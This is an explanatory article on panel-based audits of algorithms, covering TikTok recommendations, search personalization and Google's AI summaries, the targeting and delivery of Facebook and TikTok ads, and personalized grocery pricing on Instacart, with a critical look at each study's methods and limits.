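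In 2025, The Washington Post found a similar rise among American readers. It collected TikTok histories from 1,100 users, covering about 15 million videos over six months of 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. If the newspaper identified light users by how much they watched in their first days, some of their increase could be chance, since people who start with an unusually low week tend to watch more later. But chance alone would also have reduced heavy users' viewing time, which did not fall noticeably.

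### Topics that are hard to get rid of

A recommender has to balance exploitation, showing more of what a user already likes, with exploration, trying something else. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024) labelled videos in real users' timelines as exploitation or exploration and compared the results with bots and a random baseline. The balance changes with use. When sock puppets in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* liked videos, TikTok first showed them a wider range, then switched to strong exploitation after around 1,000 videos. The median donor in the 2020–2022 data would have reached that number in about 11 days, so audits with short-lived puppets may describe only a user's first week or two.

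In December 2025 the Post published an analysis of how topics enter and leave a feed, based on 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) carries the results and the method:

1. Software sorted the videos by topic, using keywords in the transcripts and on-screen text.
2. For each mental health video, the reporters counted how many others the user had seen in the previous 50 videos and in the next 50. A change from 4 to 6, for instance, counts as +2.
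3. They averaged these changes separately for videos that users had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped.
4. They compared the two averages to estimate how many skips it takes to undo one full viewing.

The figure was 1.3 skips for videos about cats or politics and 2.2 for videos about mental health. This matches the experience of a user who told the reporters that ADHD videos had led her to a helpful diagnosis but that she could no longer get rid of them. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendations work.

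The pattern is worth taking seriously, but it does not prove that TikTok treats mental health differently, because people choose when to watch and when to skip. Someone going through a difficult month may watch one mental health video, search for more and send another to a friend, and the method would attribute the whole increase to the first video. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a related project, suggested that users may want the topic only sometimes. TikTok could then infer less from a skip about what the user will want tomorrow. Researchers could test this with cloned accounts that differ only in whether they skip the next mental health video.

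### Election videos on TikTok

Studies using bots and studies using donated histories have reached different findings about politics on TikTok. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that Democratic bots received fewer videos favourable to their own side than Republican bots did, and about 7.5 percent more from the opposing side. The researchers could classify only the 22.8 percent of distinct recommended videos that had English transcripts, although a comparison with a sample of the others found no significant partisan difference. They told PsyPost that the bots imitate new users with short histories and that the study measures exposure, not persuasion.

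Viewing histories donated by American TikTok users show large differences between groups, but don't show why they exist. NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5 percent more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump, which may be because men were already watching more of them. All of this American evidence predates January 2026, when a new, majority American-owned company took over TikTok's US business and said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

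In Germany, one bot study found that TikTok recommended content about the far-right party AfD more than any other party's. Another found this only for right-leaning users, according to conference notes on the research blog Snurb. In *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (2026), Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues analysed 624 donated histories from the two months before the February 2025 federal election. Political videos made up about 5 percent of what donors saw, and traditional news about 1 percent. Most political videos matched the donors' stated preferences, and the researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme or right-wing content.

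The small share of politics is informative because the donors were unusually interested in the subject, so a typical user probably saw even less. The absence of a right-wing tilt is much less informative. The project recruited through its media partners, and one of them, Stuttgarter Zeitung, reports that about 80 percent of the 681 original donors supported the Greens or the Left Party. TikTok could have promoted the AfD heavily to right-leaning users, and little of that would have shown up in these feeds. Testing the bot studies would require histories from several hundred right-leaning users, along with the accounts they follow.

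## What have panels found about search results?

Search allows a cleaner comparison between users than TikTok, where people mostly watch whatever the app plays next and researchers can't easily have two of them request the same thing. If Ines and Paul both type the name of a political party into Google at noon, each gets a short, ordered list of links, and software can compare the two lists directly.

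Much of this research tests the idea of the "filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser set out in a 2011 book of that name. He warned that personalization could leave each person with a separate set of facts. Pariser showed screenshots from two friends who had searched Google for "Egypt" and received very different results.

### Comparing two lists

The Jaccard index divides the number of links two lists share by the number of distinct links across both. It is 1 for identical sets of links and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If Ines and Paul each get ten links and share eight, each has two links the other lacks, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67. If they shared five, it would be 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list would be the same.

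The Jaccard index ignores order, so researchers often add Kendall's tau. They check whether each pair of links appears in the same order in both lists. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If Ines gets A, B, C and Paul gets B, A, C, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

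Both measures compare only the addresses of links, so if Ines gets one newspaper's report of a speech and Paul gets another's, the links count as different even if the articles are almost identical.

### Google and Bing in 2012 and 2013

Hannák and colleagues tested personalization on real users in a study first published in 2013. On average, it changed between one and two of the ten links on a page. The top results changed less than those further down.

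The amount of personalization also depended on the query. On Google, the most personalized searches included the names of shops such as Gap and Home Depot, and terms such as "greece" and "human rights". On Bing, they included "job creation" and "tax cuts". Results for factual and health questions such as "what is gout" hardly varied. The test may have understated personalization on Google, because participants had to use an unencrypted version of the site, where Google switched off some kinds of personalization.

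These results made Pariser's example look unusual, but they didn't show whether left-wing and right-wing users received different kinds of news, because the researchers counted only how many links changed.

### The German election of 2017

*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) examined political searches before Germany's September 2017 federal election. Volunteers installed the project's browser extension 4,384 times after appeals from its partners, including the news site Spiegel Online. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the extension searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine politicians. An early Firefox version gave all its users the same ID, so the researchers had to discard about a third of the Google links. After further cleaning, they had Google results from 1,705 users.

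For the politicians, two donors who searched at the same time shared between 7.2 and 8.1 of about nine links on average. The lists for parties differed more:

| Party | Links in common | Links that differ | Links that differ, without local pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| SPD | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| FDP | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| CDU | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| The Left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
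| AfD | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CSU | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

For the CDU, these averages imply a Jaccard index of only about 0.43. This apparently strong personalization was partly regional, because many of the differing links led to local party branches. Somebody in Hamburg has good reason to get a different branch from somebody in Cologne. When the researchers removed pages that clearly belonged to a town or region, the difference between users' results fell by about half. It hardly changed for the AfD, which had few such pages in the results, or for the CSU, where news articles seemed to cause much of the variation.

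Krafft and colleagues call the remaining links the "scope for personalization". Their number is an upper limit on personalization, because the project ran no duplicate accounts to measure how much results vary for other reasons. For example, one volunteer's search for a politician returned three news stories above the results, but the same search four hours later returned none.

A few lists were also very unusual, which the averages don't show. A user near Paris who searched for "AfD" got results for the French development agency, which has the same initials. The clearest groups the researchers found were due to language. They could not check for political groups because the extension recorded donors' approximate location, browser language and login status, but not their politics. A later extension from the same Algorithm Accountability Lab began with a demographic survey.

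The audit's automated searches visibly raised the popularity of two less prominent politicians, Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt, on Google Trends.

### YouTube in two windows

YouTube had promised to remove videos with false claims about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and to keep them from appearing prominently. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, checked about two years after the election whether it had kept this promise. They recruited 99 Americans, with a fairly even mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents, to install the TubeCapture extension.

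On each of nine days, the TubeCapture extension opened YouTube in two windows, one signed in to the participant's account and one incognito. It played five "seed" videos for two minutes each, following the "up next" recommendation five times after each seed. It then ran 88 searches about the election. The 45 seeds supported the fraud claims on the first three days, were neutral on the next three and opposed the claims on the last three. Between these three-day phases, the extension deleted the history it had created.

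The search results in the two windows were nearly the same, whatever the participant's party. For 84 of the 88 queries, they contained more videos opposing the fraud claims than supporting them. Personalization greatly changed the up-next videos, but the amount of misinformation in them did not differ significantly between the windows.

The seed video mattered more. Trails that began with a video supporting the fraud claims contained more misinformation than the others, although steps from one supporting video to another made up less than 2 percent of all steps. Every participant went through the phases in the same order, so the comparison depends on YouTube no longer using a history after it is deleted. Of the roughly 12,000 videos that Twitter users had shared during the fraud controversy, only about 8,900 were still available on YouTube, so part of the good result for search may come from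 removals rather than ranking.

### What a fixed list of queries misses

Juneja and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends and from the tags on videos shared by accounts that promoted the fraud claims. They dropped any query longer than five words as too specific. Four of the remaining queries returned more support for the claims than opposition: "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage", "ballots thrown out" and "stop the seal". The last is apparently a misspelling of the slogan "stop the steal", which was also on the list but did not return more support than opposition.

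A fixed list of queries can uncover such cases, but it can't show how many people type those queries. It also removes differences in what people choose to search for, which may matter more than personalization. Before the council election, Ines might search for "council candidates" and Paul for "council wasting money", and they would read different things even if Google treated them identically.

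In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) let people search in their own words. An extension saved the Google results pages of 276 Americans in 2018 and 459 in 2020. Other records showed which news sites they visited anywhere on the web and which results they followed, meaning they visited the link within a minute.

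The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| News that people | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what people saw was about as wide as the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* on this scale, while the gap in everything they visited was about as wide as that between Fox News and Breitbart.

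### Filter bubble or choice?

Robertson and colleagues recorded both the results Google showed people and the links they clicked. The results shown to Republicans and Democrats were much more alike than the links they chose. An audit that had only the clicks would have found the two groups using Google to reach different news, and could easily have blamed Google's ranking. The finding was a serious problem for the filter-bubble account of search, and fits better with an "echo chamber", in which people choose sources that agree with them. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also provides evidence against a filter bubble, since it found that news sites had a more politically mixed audience among visitors who came through Google than among those who came by other routes.

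People's search queries explained much of the small gap in exposure. In 2020, strong Republicans and independents saw news with a slightly different slant, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the queries. This suggests that Google returned similar results for similar searches. Other algorithms may still have influenced the queries, for instance if Paul searches for a phrase he heard in a recommended video.

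The study also scored whole sites, so it would miss Google showing Democrats and Republicans different articles from the same newspaper. It covered only desktop computers and the first page of results. The participants had chosen to install the extension, and strong partisans made up more than 60 percent of the 2018 sample by design. The high share of strong partisans is less of a problem for the main finding, because a filter bubble should have been easiest to see when comparing them.

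### Summaries written by AI

In 2024 Google began placing an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model, at the top of many results pages. A user may now read an answer and leave without clicking, so a log of clicks captures even less of what people learned from a search.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

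The panel's software had recorded only web addresses, which contain the search terms but not the results, so the researchers ran every search again in April. By then, some summaries that panelists saw in March may have disappeared, and new ones may have appeared. Random errors like these would usually make the gap in click rates look smaller than it was. The method could also miss clicks, because it counted a click only if the next page matched a link in the April results. The low click rates are therefore less reliable than the difference between them.

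Pew's data also show how much the choice of queries can distort a study of summaries. Google produced a summary for 8 percent of searches with one or two words, but for 53 percent of those with ten or more. A list of politicians' names, like the one in the German study, would therefore probably trigger few summaries. Other lists can overstate how often summaries appear. An audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, for example, found summaries on 84 percent of them.

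The difference in clicks might have nothing to do with the summaries. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound needs only a number, and might not have clicked anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data with a statistical model that accounted for each panelist's habits, the length of the query and whether it was a question. People were still less likely to click when a summary appeared, although the gap was smaller for longer queries. The researchers don't claim that the summaries made people click less, since two queries of the same length can reflect different needs.

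*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that directly tested the effect of Google's AI summaries. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a Chrome extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many people quit or found ways around the extension that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

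On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose summaries were hidden. The researchers later revised the drop to 39.8 percent, in a version that PPC Land dates to June. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the randomization worked. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

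This is strong evidence that the summaries reduce visits to websites, at least among fairly active desktop users. The evidence on whether users benefit is weaker. People with and without summaries rated their search experience about the same, but a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. In August 2026 Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a second experiment, which Lazuk discussed in *Examining New Research* (2026). The paper's title states the same two findings, fewer referrals to publishers and no improvement in user experience.

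Google's summaries appeared on 42 percent of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than twice the share in Pew's study. Google probably began showing them on more searches in the ten months between the studies, but the comparison is rough because the experiment excluded light users and recorded pages live.

On 1 December 2026, Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google's tool for site owners had begun to list these clicks separately. A newspaper can now count the readers who arrive from a summary, but it still needs a comparison like the one in the experiment to estimate how many would have come without the summary.

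## What have panels found about advertisements?

Facebook's ranking selects the ordinary posts that reach Ines's feed. With an advertisement, the advertiser first chooses which users may see it, a step called targeting. For example, a bus company hiring drivers might target adults living within 30 kilometres and set a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Advertisers can also target people by age or inferred interests, upload a list of email addresses (a custom audience), or ask Facebook to find people similar to those on a list (a lookalike audience).

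The advertiser's budget usually covers only some of the eligible users, and Facebook decides which of them see the ad, a step called delivery. According to *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), platforms used to choose by auction, but their algorithms now also favour ads that they predict will be relevant to a particular user. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a study of TikTok advertising, notes in its review of earlier work that the resulting audience can differ significantly from the one the advertiser intended.

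A panel records only the joint result of targeting and delivery. If Paul sees the bus company's ad and Ines doesn't, the company may have excluded her, or Facebook may have chosen him from an audience that included them both.

### What ad archives leave out

Some platforms publish archives of the ads they carry, typically listing each ad's text, images and sponsor, and sometimes rough totals for spending and audience. These archives don't show whether a particular person saw an ad or what else was in their feed. In 2021, Facebook's public archive also left out how advertisers had targeted their ads, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). That year, Facebook gave approved researchers targeting data for more than 1.65 million political and social issue ads, according to its *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021). Those data show whom advertisers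 wanted to reach, but not who saw the ads.

An archive of political ads also lacks any that nobody identified as political. Facebook required advertisers to declare political ads and also searched for undeclared ones. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) checked 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook had missed 116,963 undeclared political ads and wrongly labelled another 40,191 ads as political, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. These figures imply that Facebook found only about one in five undeclared political ads. In 2021 Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, had given The Markup a much higher estimate of about 90 percent.

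The archive as a whole was more complete than this suggests, because advertisers had declared most of the 4.2 million political ads in the data. But the gaps were uneven. In Malaysia, Facebook missed 45 percent of the ads from obviously political pages.

The researchers found these ads without volunteers by copying the archive's website, which listed all of an advertiser's current ads, political or not. Ads that Facebook had not labelled as political disappeared from the site when they stopped running, so researchers had to know which advertisers to check and copy the ads while they were still running. Recording what volunteers see on their screens can reveal advertisers that researchers did not know to check.

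Neither method can find ads that Facebook wrongly blocks, because those ads never run. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) had volunteers submit 477 test ads to Facebook and Google during the 2018 US midterm campaign. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2 percent of the ads, while Google prohibited none.

### Collecting political ads from volunteers

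More than 16,000 people installed the Political Ad Collector, which ProPublica launched in 2017. It gathered too few conservative ads, so its staff advertised for more volunteers on Facebook and worked with Mozilla to reach a wider public. But because the volunteers were anonymous, the staff couldn't measure how far the group leaned left. Before the 2018 midterms, the survey company YouGov therefore recruited a paid panel whose politics and demographics it knew. Between 15 October and the election, 3,588 panelists each submitted at least five ads.

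More than 70 percent of the political ads reached at least twice as many people on one side of politics as on the other. ProPublica called these ads "highly targeted by ideology", but Facebook's delivery could have produced the same split. Some splits may also be due to chance. If only three people saw an ad, and each was either liberal or conservative, the split had to be at least two to one.

The most widely seen ad, which called for Donald Trump's impeachment, reached 146 panelists, or 4 percent. The project found none of the ads that investigators and reporters had linked to foreign election meddling. This is weak evidence that such ads had stopped, because a panel of this size would probably miss an ad shown to one in 10,000 users.

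The collector was better at finding individual cases. It caught political ads that Facebook had not labelled, including some from Senator Kamala Harris and Uber. It also found a page called "America Progress Now" that urged liberals to vote for Green Party candidates, who had never heard of the group.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) took over the project and in March 2020 launched Ad Observer, an extension that collects ads on Facebook and YouTube. It had more than 6,500 volunteers when Facebook demanded that the project shut down, according to Common Cause's *Facebook Demands End to NYU Program*. Many of the volunteers were members of Common Cause, an American advocacy group, so this sample may have been skewed too.

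By August 2021 the extension had about 16,000 users, but Edelson told The Markup that they saw only a very small fraction of Facebook's ads. The team's public website, the Ad Observatory, therefore took most of its data from Facebook's archive and added targeting information from volunteers, which the archive lacked. Because the website depended on Facebook, it shut down when the company disabled the researchers' accounts that month, although the extension kept working. The team later announced that it was mothballing the Observatory for lack of money, according to a user's post on Mozilla's *Reviews for Ad Observer*.

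### When unequal exposure is not discrimination in delivery

Suppose a panel has 100 men and 100 women, and 16 of the men and 4 of the women see the bus company's job ad. This could happen in at least two ways:

| | Eligible men | Eligible women | Share of eligible men shown the ad | Share of eligible women shown the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company uploads a list of past applicants | 40 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
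| The company targets all adults nearby | 100 | 100 | 16% | 4% |

In the first row, Facebook treats eligible men and women alike, and the whole gap comes from the company's list. In the second, the gap arises in delivery. The panel would record the same data in both cases, so researchers need to know how the ad was targeted to tell the cases apart.

Even a gap in delivery doesn't prove that Facebook's system predicted women would be less interested in driving a bus. The men may spend more time on Facebook and so see more ads of every kind. Clothing shops may also bid more to reach women and so outbid the bus company more often.

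Auditors can get better evidence by buying ads themselves, because they then know the targeting. The think tank Upturn ran a job ad for a bus driver, and Facebook showed it to four times as many men as women, according to a court filing cited by ProPublica. Paired ads, a method described in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), are a better test still. The auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, one expected to reach more men and the other more women. Differences in time spent online or in competing bids should affect both ads similarly, so they can't easily explain why one reaches a more male audience. If both ads are for jobs with the same requirements, differences in qualifications are also unlikely to explain it.

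This method costs money and depends on what the platform reports to advertisers. LinkedIn's reports, for instance, did not break down an ad's audience by gender or age, according to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021).

### Who sees scams and clickbait on Facebook

Ali and colleagues used a panel to examine ad delivery. They recruited 184 Americans through Facebook ads and the survey platform Prolific, and paid them up to $60 each for three months of data. Between November 2021 and September 2022, a modified version of Ad Observer recorded the ads in participants' desktop Facebook feeds, along with the targeting information Facebook provides to explain why a user sees an ad. The analysis covers the 132 participants who contributed at least 30 ads.

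The researchers and two trained students sorted 32,587 ads into categories, and participants rated some of the ads they had seen. Participants disliked about half of the clickbait, deceptive and apparently prohibited ads, and 44 percent of ads for sensitive products such as loans, gambling and weight-loss programmes, compared with 29 percent of neutral ads. The researchers called the first four categories "problematic". These ads made up 12 percent of what the average participant saw, but some participants saw far more of them than others. For example, 36 participants received 80 percent of all showings of deceptive ads.

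To separate delivery from targeting, the researchers looked at ads whose advertisers had left the default setting, which made all American adults eligible. About a fifth of the ads were of this kind. If older people saw more problematic ads among these too, the advertisers' targeting couldn't be the reason. The table gives the differences in percentage points:

| Comparison | All ads | Ads open to all adults |
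|---|---|---|
| Problematic ads, people born before 1980 compared with younger people | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Problematic ads, women compared with everyone else | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Clickbait, Black compared with white participants | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Deceptive ads, Hispanic compared with non-Hispanic participants | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

This is good evidence that delivery contributed to the age gap. It doesn't show that Facebook used age directly, because the system may have learned from older people clicking on such ads more often. The researchers also couldn't see advertisers' budgets. Most of the gender gap came from financial ads, which included useful savings accounts as well as expensive loans, so women weren't necessarily better off for seeing fewer of them.

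The results on race and ethnicity are less certain. Black participants saw more clickbait, and delivery may have caused this gap too. Ali and colleagues attribute it only to advertisers' targeting, because the difference was not significant among ads open to everyone. But the estimate for those ads fell only from 1.3 points to 1.1, and it lost significance because the smaller set of ads made it less precise. The result for Hispanic participants is based on only 16 people.

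### What happens when people swap ads

Panels can also test whether ads personalized for someone suit them better than ads personalized for someone else. For *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Lam, Pandit and colleagues built a browser extension that replaces ads on any website. For a week, it recorded the ads participants received. The researchers then paired participants at random and, for another week, showed each person ads meant for their partner. Of the 402 people who set up the extension, 244 completed the study.

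On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' interest in the ads they had seen averaged 3.89 in the first week and 2.74 after the swap. Their feeling that the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. The ads that people normally receive therefore suit them better than a stranger's, though the first week's scores were close to the neutral score of 4. The swap can't show whether targeting or delivery accounts for the better fit, because it disrupts both. It also breaks any connection between an ad and the page it appears on, such as an ad for hiking boots beside an article about a mountain.

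After a week of seeing their partner's ads, participants were also about 17 percent more interested in them, on average, than they had been before the swap. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the success of targeted ads may come from familiarity. The study had no group that kept its own ads for both weeks, so it can't show how much ratings would have changed without the swap. Participants still preferred their own ads at the end. The extension didn't change ads on their phones, which probably weakened the effect of the swap.

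Participants remembered ads poorly. In the first week, they recognized 41 percent of the ads they had seen, but also said they recognized 21 percent of ads they had not seen. Only 27 percent of the ads that loaded came into view.

### Ads for teenagers on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose ads for people they know to be minors. The ban covers only ads that the platform is paid to show, so it doesn't cover, for instance, a video in which a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to promote it.

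In December 2025, Solarova and colleagues studied advertising on TikTok in Germany. They used three pairs of sock puppets, each with a "minor" aged 16 or 17 and an "adult" aged 20 or 21 who shared an interest. The puppets watched TikTok for an hour a day over ten days, and liked and bookmarked videos on their topic. An AI model then sorted the 7,095 videos into formal ads bought from TikTok, promotions that the creator had labelled, unlabelled promotions and everything else. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers in about 90 percent of 113 checks.

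| Interest and age group | Formal ads | Other promotions | Share of other promotions matching the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 93 | 88% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiling in formal ads. That conclusion rests on only 28 ads, and 3 of the 7 shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming. The evidence that minors receive other kinds of personalized promotions is much stronger. In the study's main comparison, these promotions matched minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched adults' interests, after subtracting a baseline. But the other promotions shown to adults also closely matched their interests. TikTok's ordinary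 recommender probably explains both results, since an account that likes every gaming video will also receive gaming promotions. Minors still got personalized marketing, mostly through promotions that the ban does not cover.

TikTok's public archive would not include most of this marketing. It lists creators' promotions only if the creators label them, and unlabelled promotions made up 56 percent of all the advertising in the study.

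The puppets isolate the effect of the declared age, which a panel of real users cannot do, but six accounts can't show how much advertising teenagers typically see. The puppets also used TikTok's website, while many teenagers use the phone app. The Australian Ad Observatory's screen-recording app covers phones, but it saves only what it detects as an ad, so it might discard unlabelled promotions. TikTok's exported watch history includes these promotions but doesn't mark them, so researchers would have to examine the ordinary videos too, and teenagers would have to share much more of what they watch.

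## What have panels found about prices?

An online shop can vary what it charges as well as what it shows. Suppose Ines and Paul open the same grocery app, pick the same store and look at the same dozen eggs. Ines sees a price of $3.99 and Paul sees $4.79. Three practices could explain the gap:

- **Personalized pricing** uses data about the customer to set the price. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts browsing history, location and demographic information among such data, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Critics call the practice surveillance pricing. The shop may have inferred that Paul rarely compares prices.
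- **Random price testing** is a form of A/B testing. The shop assigns customers to groups by chance and shows the groups different prices, to learn how sales respond. Paul may have landed in the more expensive group.
- **Demand-based pricing**, or dynamic pricing, changes the price as supply and demand change. Paul may have opened the app after Ines, when eggs were running low.

The two screens would look the same in each case. If Ines and Paul check at the same moment, changing demand can't explain the gap. Search audits also send requests simultaneously to remove the effect of time. The other two practices are harder to separate. A researcher can compare many shoppers to see whether prices vary with age, income or shopping history, or create two identical accounts. If the identical accounts get different prices, personal data can't be the reason.

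Panels can't detect some price tests by comparing shoppers. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, describe a typical experiment in which a platform raises the prices of some products and leaves the others unchanged. If every customer sees the same set of prices, there will be no differences between shoppers for a panel to find.

### Earlier price checks

Crowdsourced price checks go back to at least 2013, when Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues tested a browser extension called $heriff in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*. When a user highlighted a price, the extension requested the same page from 14 places around the world. Between January and May, 340 users in 18 countries made 1,500 checks on 600 sites. The researchers then collected prices from 21 retailers every day for a week. At most of these retailers, prices differed by 10 to 30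 percent between locations, and exchange rates could not explain the gaps.

Volunteers chose what to check with $heriff, but the researchers' own machines fetched the prices for comparison, so the tool was good at finding price differences between places but poor at finding them between people. To test for differences between people, the researchers trained one browser profile to seem affluent and another to seem budget-conscious. Both profiles got the same prices when they checked at the same time and from the same place.

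A year later, for *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues paid 300 Americans $1 each to run a set of searches across 16 retail and travel sites. As in the team's study of Google and Bing, two fresh browsers repeated each search to measure the noise. On most sites, fewer than 0.5 percent of products had inconsistent prices, but some differences were large. One participant saw a hotel priced at $633, while both fresh browsers showed it at $565.

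The researchers could not tell what had caused the gaps because the participants differed in too many ways, so they switched to accounts they controlled. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered lower hotel prices to members. Expedia and Hotels.com ran A/B tests that placed more expensive hotels higher for some visitors. Hannak and colleagues call this price steering, because it changes the order of the products, not their prices. An audit that compares prices for a fixed list of products would miss it.

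A successor to $heriff compared prices between real users by sending each request through other users' browsers. In *Who is fiddling with prices?* (2017), Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues reported that several retailers charged users in the same country different prices. They concluded that the cause was A/B testing, not personal data.

### The Instacart study

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the price-testing firm Eversight in 2022. It began offering price tests to retailers in 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative examined Instacart's prices with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit newsroom.

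The researchers ran five tests, each at one store. In four of them, volunteers from across the country joined a video call, chose the same store on Instacart and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. For the fifth test, volunteers met in a room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C., so their location could not explain any price differences. The results looked the same as in the online tests.

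In all, 437 people reported prices, but only 193 submissions were usable. Many of the others lacked items or showed the wrong package size or store. Such mistakes probably had little to do with the prices people saw, so they reduced the study's precision more than they biased its results.

About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. On those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. A box of corn flakes, for example, cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69 at the same store. The totals for whole baskets differed by about 7 percent on average:

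| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

These five gaps average 6.3 percent, perhaps because the published examples leave out some totals.

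The screenshots also showed differences in advertised savings, which a study that recorded only the amount due would have missed. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others.

Two shoppers who were shown different prices for the same eggs are enough to prove that prices varied. But the study can't show how many Instacart customers were affected, because the volunteers came mainly from the two organisations' own followers and the researchers tested only a few stores.

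### Were the prices random?

Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to groups at random and had used no personal, demographic or behavioural information to set item prices. Consistent with this, the study found no statistically meaningful relation between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. Albrecht (2025) concludes in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* that the evidence points to ordinary A/B testing.

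How much weight this null result can bear depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. For a comparison of two groups, a common approximation is

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A real gap of this size would produce a statistically significant result about four times in five. The shares of shoppers at each total in North Canton imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 percent of the basket. If the other stores were similar, the results are:

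| Comparison | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| Half of the 193 shoppers with the other half | 1.0% |
| A tenth of the shoppers with the rest | 1.7% |
| Half of about 90 shoppers with the other half | 1.5% |

The study would therefore almost certainly have detected it if women had always received the lowest total and men the highest, but it could easily have missed a 1 percent surcharge on a small minority. The study assumes a household spends $17,424 a year on groceries, so a 1 percent surcharge would add $174 a year.

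The test of shopping history, which the last row approximates, was weaker than the demographic tests. The researchers did not ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, so the result comes only from the two Target stores. They also asked only how often volunteers had used Instacart, not what they had bought. Some volunteers opened their accounts for the study, so Instacart would have had little purchase history to use in personalizing their prices.

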